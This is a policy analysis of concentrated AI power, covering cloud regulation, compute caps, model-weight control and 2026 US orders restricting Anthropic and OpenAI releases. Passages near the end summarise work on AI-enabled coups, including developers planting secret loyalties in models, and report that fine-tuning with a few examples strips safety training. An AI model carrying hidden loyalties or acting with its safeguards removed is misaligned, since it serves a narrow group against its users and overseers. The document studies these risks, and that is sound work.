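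Ramzanali and Rajan think their law would have prevented the cut-off. It probably would have made the cut-off harder, but the outcome depends on who counts as similarly situated. Anthropic could argue that a start-up about to join its main competitor differs from an independent one. Windsurf could reply that Anthropic still served Cursor, another coding start-up, even though OpenAI's investment fund had led an early funding round for Cursor. A regulator would have to decide quickly, since a start-up can lose its users in weeks. A simple requirement of 90 days' notice might have protected Windsurf nearly as well and left an official much less to judge.

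One dispute can show that a developer is able to harm a customer in this way, but not how often developers do it. There is at least one similar case. In January 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor, blocking a customer of its own customer. A count of cut-offs would also miss the start-ups that change their plans because of what a supplier might do.

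### Cloud rules in the EU and Britain

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) could impose utility-like duties on cloud companies. It applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. On June 25, 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should both count as gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds, which are based partly on user counts. The Commission instead pointed to their size, the cost of switching away from them and the way their AI tools and partnerships attract customers.

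Designation would limit how far the two companies could favour their own products and require them to let customers move their data and connect to other services, Foo reported for Reuters. They would have six months to comply. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*.

The European Commission's decision on whether to name AWS and Azure gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) has taken longer than expected. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had a draft ready. By December 6 the Commission had still not confirmed a designation, although two unnamed sources had told Reuters that one was coming (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). Whatever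 the Commission decides, another EU law, the Data Act, will ban charges for switching between clouds from January 12, 2027.

Even a confirmed designation may do little for an AI developer that needs a hundred thousand chips, because being able to move data to another cloud does not help if that cloud has no free chips. Legislators wrote the DMA's duties with search engines, app stores and social networks in mind, and the European Commission has a separate investigation open into whether those duties work for cloud computing.

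Britain has relied more on persuasion. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud computing. Its report, *Cloud services market investigation*, recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write rules for each. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for the time being and instead accepted voluntary changes, mainly better connections between clouds and lower "egress fees", which customers pay to take data out of a cloud. In *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026), Microsoft promised to make its changes promptly, but only for customers in the United Kingdom.

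The promises are not binding, as Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* pointed out, and they overlap with what EU law will soon require. Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* lists the government's instruction to support economic growth among the reasons for the board's choice. Smaller cloud companies had complained that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior officials. The CMA says its chairman, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision. This shows how a regulator can find significant market power and still hold back from using its strongest tool, but it does not prove regulatory capture.

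The CMA reviewed the results in October 2026 and found that AWS and Microsoft had cut their switching fees but needed to do more (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). It left open a full cloud investigation (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). On the same day, it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, including Windows and Office. That designation could also affect the cloud market, because the CMA is concerned that Microsoft's software licences disadvantage other clouds. The final decision is due by February 13, 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

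### Public compute

A government can also spread access to compute by supplying some itself. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option, by analogy with public libraries or a postal service that competes with private couriers. The private owners keep all their chips, but a researcher or start-up that they turn away can use the government's compute instead.

Existing programmes are far too small to give a leading developer that choice. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is about 0.1% of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of that year. It is plenty for university research but not for training a leading model. Public programmes can also depend on the companies whose power they are supposed to offset. When the US government started its National AI Research Resource pilot in 2024,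 Microsoft contributed $20 million of credits for its own cloud.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a more ambitious version in 2024. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would get a share of an advanced AI system's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. If governments reserved a tenth of the world's AI compute as of the end of 2025, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, and divided it equally among 8.2 billion people, each person could use one H100 for about 21 seconds a day.

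Most people would probably sell such an allowance, and the most eager buyers might be the companies that already use the most compute. The scheme would then work like a cash payment, and the chips would run much the same models as before. If selling were banned, people would keep the allowance but still spend it on some company's model, under that company's terms of use. In either case, the owners of the data centres would still decide what to build and where. The government would also gain power, because it would have to decide who qualifies and what uses are allowed.

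### Objections

Many people think AI changes too quickly for this kind of regulation, and the CMA's board gave changing technology some weight when it chose voluntary measures. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the layers stay the same even as products change, that a few companies still control chips and clouds, and that waiting gives those companies time to entrench themselves. They seem right about chips and clouds. For models, market share swung from OpenAI to Anthropic in two years, which is some evidence that competition can work without a rule. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for a few months before the next one takes over. That is possible, but they don't show that it has happened.

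Dividing shared costs would be another difficulty for a regulator who set prices. Suppose a model that cost $5 billion to train serves both the developer's own products and outside customers, and the outside customers account for 20% of use but 40% of revenue. Their share of the training cost is $1 billion if it is divided by use and $2 billion if it is divided by revenue. The regulator would have to choose a method, and the company would know far more about the figures.

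Neutrality avoids this problem by comparing customers with each other, but it can fail when the developer competes with those customers. Suppose a developer charges every coding product, including its own, $80 a month per user for its model. Its own product sells for $90 and costs another $20 to run. An independent rival with the same costs loses $10 per user at that price. The developer's product also loses $10 on paper, but the $80 stays within the company, so the company still makes money if running the model costs less than $70 per user. The rival goes out of business even though both products are charged the same price. To stop this, the regulator would need to control prices after all or separate the two businesses.

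Regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. For decades American regulators let AT&T forbid its customers to attach other companies' devices to its network, until the Federal Communications Commission ended the ban in 1968. A large AI company can afford lawyers to deal with a complicated rule, while a start-up may not be able to. The DMA addresses this by applying only to companies that the European Commission has designated, and the Vanderbilt draft could do the same with a threshold for revenue or compute. A threshold would spare small developers but would not stop large ones from lobbying over how officials apply the rule.

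People who worry mainly about concentrated power have a more basic objection, that such rules leave the owner in charge. If a neutrality rule covered SpaceX's data centres, SpaceX could no longer refuse Anthropic chips that it would rent to a similar customer. That would matter a lot to Anthropic, but Musk would keep his majority of the votes and could still decide how many data centres to build, how much capacity to keep for Grok and what to train Grok to do. Separation goes further, because SpaceX would have to give up either the data centres or the AI developer, but Musk could choose which to keep and would still fully control it. American electricity regulation ran into the same limit. State commissions set the prices that local power companies could charge, but a few holding companies controlled many of those companies, and Congress needed a separate law in 1935 to deal with the holding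 companies.

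## Limits on how much compute one owner may hold

A compute cap would limit how many chips a company can buy, which a neutrality rule does not do. No country has tried a cap, so the evidence comes from studies of whether governments could enforce one and from the history of limits on similar assets, especially radio spectrum.

### Why governments can control compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware. They compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and rate only compute highly on all four properties that would help a regulator. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas anyone who knows an algorithm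 can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

The small number of suppliers may matter most for a limit on ownership, because a regulator could start from the records of a few chip makers instead of searching for data centres. Google and Amazon design some chips for their own use, but an outside manufacturer still makes them and knows how many it delivered.

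Sastry and colleagues focus mainly on preventing dangerous uses of AI and write little about ownership. But they suggest it may become important to narrow the gap in compute between a few AI companies and everyone else, partly by giving researchers access to public compute.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute governance could "prop up the powerful". Large companies might capture the agency that runs it. A register of chips would attract spies, and a mechanism for switching off chips remotely would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If several parties had to approve each large training run, none could act alone, but any one of them could block it. To reduce these risks, they recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the rules regularly and adding procedural safeguards. A cap on the largest owners would easily exempt small-scale computing. Capture would be harder to avoid,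 because the agency would be dealing with a handful of well-known companies.

### What regulators can do now

Export controls are the most developed tool. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but these controls don't limit what an American company owns at home.

For a while the US had the beginnings of a register of large owners. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and power of their largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main reporting duties now concern models. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on leading AI models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.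 In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily published figures on how it divides its compute.

Checks on cloud customers would be fairly easy to introduce. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much compute each customer uses. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers, but had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later.

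Other tools would build the limits into the chips. One design would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed number of approved chips, so that nobody could join them into a larger cluster. Another would disable each chip unless a regulator regularly renewed its digital licence. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called such mechanisms highly speculative. Sales records, audits and site visits would probably be enough to enforce a cap on ownership without them. A cap on particular uses would be harder to enforce, because counting the chips in a building doesn't show what they are computing.

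### The American spectrum cap

Mobile networks carry calls and data on radio frequencies, called spectrum, which governments license area by area. In 1994 the FCC decided that no company could hold more than 45 megahertz (MHz) of mobile spectrum in one area. About 180 MHz was available, so each company was limited to about 25%, and at least four companies were needed to use all of it.

The FCC generally counted a licence against anyone who owned at least 20% of the company that held it. It raised the spectrum cap to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999, because fewer networks could survive there. In November 2001 it extended the higher cap to the whole country and scheduled its repeal for January 1, 2003. The commissioners thought competition had become strong enough, and that a fixed cap might stop operators from getting the spectrum they needed for new services.

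The FCC has since judged purchases case by case. It looks more closely when a company would hold more than about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area, but it can still approve the deal. After the repeal, Cingular merged with AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, reducing the number of national operators from six to four.

The cap's effect is hard to determine. Operators' average revenue per minute of calls fell from about 47 cents in 1994 to 11 cents in 2002, but it kept falling after the repeal, to 7 cents in 2005. Digital technology was cutting costs throughout. The cap also covered the whole country, so there were no uncapped American markets for comparison. In 2009, the economists Thomas Hazlett and Roberto Muñoz compared 28 countries and estimated that customers gain a lot when governments license more spectrum and more companies compete. This supports the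 aim of a cap, but they didn't test whether caps achieve it.

The theoretical case is stronger. A dominant company may pay for spectrum just to keep it from a competitor. Suppose a new operator could earn $100 million from a licence. The dominant company could earn only $80 million by using it, but would lose $50 million if the new operator entered the market. It will therefore bid up to $130 million and win, although the new operator would make better use of the licence. A cap prevents this. Something similar could happen with chips when they are scarce. They were scarce in early 2026, when rental prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI.

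The repeal also gave officials more discretion. Under the cap, a company could work out for itself whether it could buy a licence. Now it has to persuade the commissioners, whom the president appoints. In 2019 they approved the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint by three votes to two, along party lines.

Radio spectrum is easier to cap than compute. The government issues every licence, so it knows who holds what, and the total grows only when the government releases more. A limit in megahertz can therefore stay the same for years. A limit of 5 million H100-equivalents would have equalled a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but only about 8% a year later if the total tripled.

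### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government came close to percentage limits on compute in January 2025, when the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited where companies could place their chips, but not how many they could own. It was meant to keep the most powerful AI in the United States and allied countries, and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

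The rule put the United States and 18 close allies in a top group and countries under arms embargo, including China and Russia, in a bottom group. Most of the world was in between. A large American cloud company could apply for a general approval to build data centres abroad without a licence for each one. In return, it had to keep at least 50% of its AI compute in the United States and place no more than 25% in countries outside the top group, with no more than 7% in any one of them. A company with a million H100-equivalents, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have sent up to 70,000 to India.

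These percentages applied to each company's own total, so the largest companies could send the most chips abroad. With 5 million H100-equivalents, Google could have placed 350,000 in a middle-group country. Local buyers without special approval would have shared an allowance of about 50,000 per country through 2027. The rule might therefore have increased the hyperscalers' share of compute in those countries.

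On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration objected that the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-tier. The rule shows that officials can write percentage limits in terms of computing power, but it never took effect, so we don't know whether they could have enforced those limits. It would also have given the Commerce Department a lot of power over foreign governments and cloud companies, because the department decided how to group countries and which companies qualified for approval.

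### Who has proposed compute quotas

The idea of copying the spectrum cap is hard to trace. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, report that antitrust scholars have argued for "compute quotas" inspired by spectrum caps, but they don't name the scholars. The two works they cite appear, from their titles, to be about spatial injustice and about language models in medicine.

Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, raised a similar concern in December 2025, warning that three companies controlled two thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the three largest owners had about 54% of AI compute. Wheeler's figure is closer to the three largest companies' share of cloud computing. The report of his remarks mentions a call for modern rules but no quota.

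More detailed proposals limit something other than one owner's share. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario called Plan A, in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots. The state sells companies permits, which they can trade freely, and uses the revenue to pay every citizen a dividend. Ownership stays concentrated because the permits go to the highest bidder. In that respect, Plan A is much like a tax on compute.

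*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly limit on the computing that companies do to serve consumers, with allowances they can save or sell. The limit leaves out training, because limiting all AI computing might harm research. A company that kept its best model for its own use would therefore not need allowances for it.

Some proposals for international agreements limit the size of training runs or clusters, but none of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) caps one owner's share of compute. Four of the eight include numerical limits, and the largest training run they would allow ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would also regulate any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. An owner could still hold millions of chips under most of these limits by dividing them among smaller clusters or training runs.

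### How a 20% cap would work

Suppose a government caps each owner at 20% of the world's AI compute and one owner has 25%, roughly Google's share at the end of 2025. If the world total is 100 points, the owner can sell 5 points to other companies to comply. If it scraps chips instead, it has to scrap 6.25 points, because the total shrinks too, and 18.75 is 20% of the remaining 93.75. It can also stop buying until the total reaches 125 points, when its 25 points would be 20%.

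The wait would be short, about 3.1 months if the other companies' compute triples each year. World AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Because the owner has stopped buying, the other companies have to supply all of the growth, increasing their compute from 75 points to 100. If the owner's compute were also tripling each year, the total would grow by a quarter in about 2.4 months.

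| Cap | Points to sell | Points to scrap | Wait if only the others grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 6.25 | 3.1 months |
| 15% | 10 | 11.8 | 6.9 months |
| 10% | 15 | 16.7 | 12 months |

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, used the third option with spectrum in 2017. BT held 42% of the spectrum that networks could use immediately. Ofcom stopped it from buying more of that kind in the next auction, but did not make it sell any. This approach avoids a forced sale, which could depress prices and lead to lawsuits over property rights. It works well for compute because the total grows so fast that the share of an owner who can't buy more falls quickly.

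For the same reason, a cap on an owner's share of total compute wouldn't limit the owner's growth for long. Once the owner is down to 20% of the total, it can triple its compute every year as long as everyone else does.

If the owner sells, the effect on concentration depends on who buys. If Google sold its 5 points to small companies, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration would fall by 225 points. If Microsoft bought 3 of Google's 5 points and Amazon bought 2, the index would fall by only 62.

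### Renting, affiliates and foreign rivals

The simplest way for a company to avoid a cap on ownership is to rent compute. OpenAI rented almost all of its compute in 2025, so the cap would not have applied to it. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year. Within five years they would use about 80%, while possibly owning very little of it.

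A cap on ownership could even hurt developers that rent. Google could cut its share from 25% to 20% by selling chips that its cloud business had been renting to other companies, leaving DeepMind with as many as before. The buyers might keep those chips for their own use rather than rent them out again.

The government could instead count rented chips against both the owner and the tenant, at least under long contracts. The FCC later did this with long-term spectrum leases. Under such a rule, the Colossus 1 data centre would count towards both SpaceX's limit and Anthropic's. This seems right for a rule about power, since the tenant decides what to run and the owner decides whether to renew the lease.

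A company might also divide its chips among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this problem for rules that apply to large AI developers. They point out that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example under banking law if they are under common control, or under labour law if they operate as an integrated enterprise. There are so few leading developers that an attempt to split one up on paper would probably be obvious.

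Partial ownership is harder to judge. Musk also runs Tesla, which has its own AI chips, and a regulator would have to decide whether to add them to SpaceX's. If the FCC's 20% ownership test applied, OpenAI's compute would count towards Microsoft's limit, because Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. The two companies together could have more than 20% of the world's compute, depending on how many of the chips OpenAI uses already belong to Microsoft.

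People who worry about China may object that a cap would hold back only American companies. Spectrum caps don't have this problem, because a foreign operator can't take away frequencies that an American company isn't allowed to use. But an American company at a cap of 20% of the world's compute would still own about four times as much as all Chinese companies combined, or about one and a half times as much if the highest estimate of smuggling is right. Other American companies would probably buy many of the chips that the capped owner gave up. The objection is stronger against a much lower cap, or against a rule that made owners scrap chips. A forced sale would also need export controls, because Google would have to sell about 5% of the world's compute, which is about as much as all Chinese companies own.

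### Efficiency gains

A cap limits the number of chips an owner may hold, but companies keep finding ways to do more with each chip. Sastry and colleagues expected a given level of ability to need less compute each year, while the best models would need more. A fixed limit on the number of operations would then cover a growing number of ordinary models and miss some capable ones.

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that includes the later stages of training, and many of the models took considerably less. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

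This is much less than earlier trends suggested. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year, although its data on the largest developers are limited after early 2025. If that growth had continued, a leading model in 2026 would have taken between 1.3 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations, more than ten times as many as most of Anthropic's models.

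An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training, and might average 30% of that in a real training run. At that rate, about 43,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. Those chips would make up about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An owner with 20% of that compute could in principle complete one such run every day.

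So a 20% cap wouldn't stop an owner from training a leading model, and a 5% cap wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. A cap would mainly limit how many experiments the owner could run and how many copies of a model it could use at once, both of which still matter a lot. Kaplan thinks algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

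A cap on each company's share of the world's compute works as well as before if every company becomes more efficient at the same rate, but it fails if one company has a better method than the rest. Suppose a company has 5% of the world's compute and a secret method that lets it do six times as much with each chip. Its 5% then does the work of 30%, while the other companies still have 95%, so its share of effective compute is 30/125, or 24%. A 20% cap on chips would not restrict this company, because it owns only 5% of them.

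Some developers have instead proposed limits based on the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would reflect better algorithms as well as more chips. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss also measures what a model can do without accounting for how many copies its owner can run.

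### Measuring the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to a company once it passes a certain size. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI, and they suggest spending on compute as an alternative. They want to decide which developers should follow safety rules, but a cap on compute would need a similar definition.

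They developed this approach in response to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The governor vetoed it. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below the threshold but better at programming and mathematics than many larger ones. It did well partly because it used more compute on each answer, which a limit on training compute does not count.

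Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used to produce artificial training data, to run failed training attempts that a developer restarted, and to continue a model's learning after release. Each choice would give developers a way to stay just below the limit.

A company's spending is easier to audit, and it includes rented chips as well as purchased ones. But it measures the compute a company adds each year rather than the total it controls. A company that bought 5 million chips last year and none this year would report little new spending on compute and still control all of them. The same spending can also buy very different amounts of compute because, for example, Google pays less for the chips it designs than a smaller company pays Nvidia.

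A spending threshold can also miss a small but capable developer. If renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $280 million, so a company could complete three in a year for less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to smaller ones.

Missing small developers matters less for a cap on concentrated power. The best measure is probably how much compute a company owns or rents on long contracts. The regulator could first check spending to decide which companies to audit.

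### Who would run the cap

The agency would have to estimate the world's total compute, and how long a company had to stop buying could depend on that estimate. Epoch AI estimates Google's share at 21% to 29%. Under a 20% cap, Google would have to stop buying for about three weeks at the lower figure and more than five months at the higher one. The agency would also decide which companies to count as one owner, and it might have to approve the buyers of surplus chips. Officials could use any of these decisions to favor a company.

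A fixed percentage with published counting rules would leave them less room to do so, as the original spectrum cap did. Companies would still ask for exceptions, most likely on national security grounds, and these requests would be hard to refuse and hard for outsiders to check. A president who could grant them would have great power over the largest AI companies. The US government can already put pressure on developers without a formal licensing law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, in June 2026 it effectively restricted the release of some of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

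If the cap covers only private owners, the state can become the largest owner of compute without breaking it. A law could apply the same percentage to public agencies, but the agency enforcing it would then have to inspect military and intelligence data centres run by the same government that appoints the agency's leaders.

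## Control over model weights

A compute cap would limit how many copies of a model its owner can run, but the owner could still be the only one with the model. To end that exclusive control, a government would have to deal with the weights themselves, which differ from both chips and shares.

### Copying, releasing and running weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An employee could send it over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, and the company would still have its copy. A government can move power from one owner to another by forcing a sale of chips, but with weights it can only add holders or restrict what the holders do, unless it orders a company to delete its model.

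A developer can't recall model weights once other people have downloaded them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't delete the copies on people's own machines. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can withdraw a model within hours.

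Whoever gets a copy still needs compute to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model needs at least 13 H100s, or in practice two servers of eight. That is far fewer than the 43,000 H100s needed for three months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But an owner with 5 million H100s could run about 300,000 copies at once. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same distinction between a model, which can be copied without using anything up, and the machines that run it, which are scarce.

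### How far open models trail closed ones

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights other people can download, run and adapt. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed one by about three months on average since 2023. That estimate is more than a year old, and the gap may have changed. A gap remained in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) listed Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, among models less capable than its own Fable 5.

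Comparisons of released models also understate how long a developer has its best model to itself. Anthropic first let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model and released a model of the same class to the public less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If open models then take another three months to catch up, the developer and its chosen partners lead everybody else by several months, though less than six.

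### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such a lead could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this check.

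Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader alone. A developer could build secret loyalties into models that an army or a government later relies on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning and persuasion. Those people might be company executives, military officers or a head of state.

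Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, to audit them for hidden loyalties, and to secure them against tampering by employees. They also want companies to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access. They recommend that governments write these safeguards into contracts and laws, and give both the executive and the legislature enough technical staff to oversee developers. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They advise against merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks make that necessary.

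The argument rests on scenarios, since nobody has attempted such a coup. It depends heavily on how much advantage a lead of a few months would give. At the present pace, even six months seems too short for a company to turn better software into physical force. If AI research sped up fivefold, six months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. A head of state would need a shorter lead than a company, because the state already has an army.

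### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights ends exclusive access to it. A start-up that runs its own copy can't lose access the way Windsurf lost Claude, and researchers can study the model without asking permission.

The developer still has its compute and research staff, and it decides whether to publish the next model. Many people who download the weights could not run them at full size. According to a count Gomes cites, only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered GPUs. Elsewhere, people mostly have to use smaller models that fit on ordinary servers.

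The main danger is that anyone can remove a published model's safeguards with a little more training. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Gomes points out that Qi and colleagues also broke a closed model, through the retraining service that OpenAI sold, and concludes that restrictions on publishing miss the real weakness. This seems only half right, because a company that sells retraining can screen the examples, ban the customer or close the service, but nobody can impose these controls on a person with a private copy.

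### Compulsory licences and hosting

A court or regulator could instead require a developer to license its model to a limited number of others. No court appears to have ordered this for model weights, so the nearest evidence is the 1956 decree on Bell's patents. Licensees with their own copies could run and retrain the model without asking the developer for permission. They would still need chips, and within a year they would probably need a licence for a newer model.

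Every licensee is also another target for thieves. If each of ten holders has a 5% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 40%. The government would have to choose licensees it trusted to keep the weights secure, and could favour its friends. It might also have to pay the developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, and unpublished weights are probably trade secrets.

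Hosting a model avoids most of the theft risk, because customers use it without getting a copy, and a neutrality rule could cover the terms of access. But hosting spreads much less power than distributing the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their clouds until a single order to Anthropic in June 2026 removed it from all three.

### Shared approval of the most powerful uses

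A third approach leaves the weights with one developer but requires several people or bodies to agree before anyone uses the weights in especially powerful ways, such as retraining the model without its safeguards or running a hundred thousand copies on a secret project.

Cryptography can partly enforce shared control over model weights. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. In a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a random parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, while two points are consistent with every possible key. But once three people have unlocked the weights, whoever runs the machine could copy them, so the scheme also needs hardware that prevents the unlocked weights from leaving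 it.

Requiring more approvals makes a coup harder but also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose each of five approvers has a 10% chance of going along with a coup and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request. If three approvals are enough, plotters succeed 0.9% of the time and legitimate requests fail 0.9% of the time. If all five must agree, plotters almost never succeed, but 41% of legitimate requests fail. During a cyberattack, blocking those requests could be a serious danger.

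These figures assume that the approvers decide independently, but they won't if the same chief executive or president can dismiss all of them. Garrido-Merchán describes a different source of approvers, in the tradition of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries and irrigation systems that their users govern together. The members set the rules, monitor one another and penalise anyone who breaks them. A group of universities and companies could hold a model's weights on these terms and, unlike if it published them, could exclude people. The group would still need compute, and members who paid for most of it would probably expect the most influence over decisions.

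### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government showed how much power it already has over weights it doesn't own. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either version, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality straight away, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's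 letter did not specify the security concern.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the government did not publish evidence against it.

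The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and that three of the department's published opinions held that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

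The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

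### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. OpenAI began on June 26 with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this should not become the norm. After more government testing, it released the model to everyone on July 9.

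A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". This was probably legally correct. But OpenAI's main competitor had lost its best product overnight two weeks earlier, which must have made the request harder to refuse. The threat was not the only reason OpenAI cooperated, though, since a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said it was already working with the government on the release before the order to Anthropic.

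### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the order to Anthropic. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The director has to consult other officials, but they can't veto the decision and all serve the same president, so approval is not shared. Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together.

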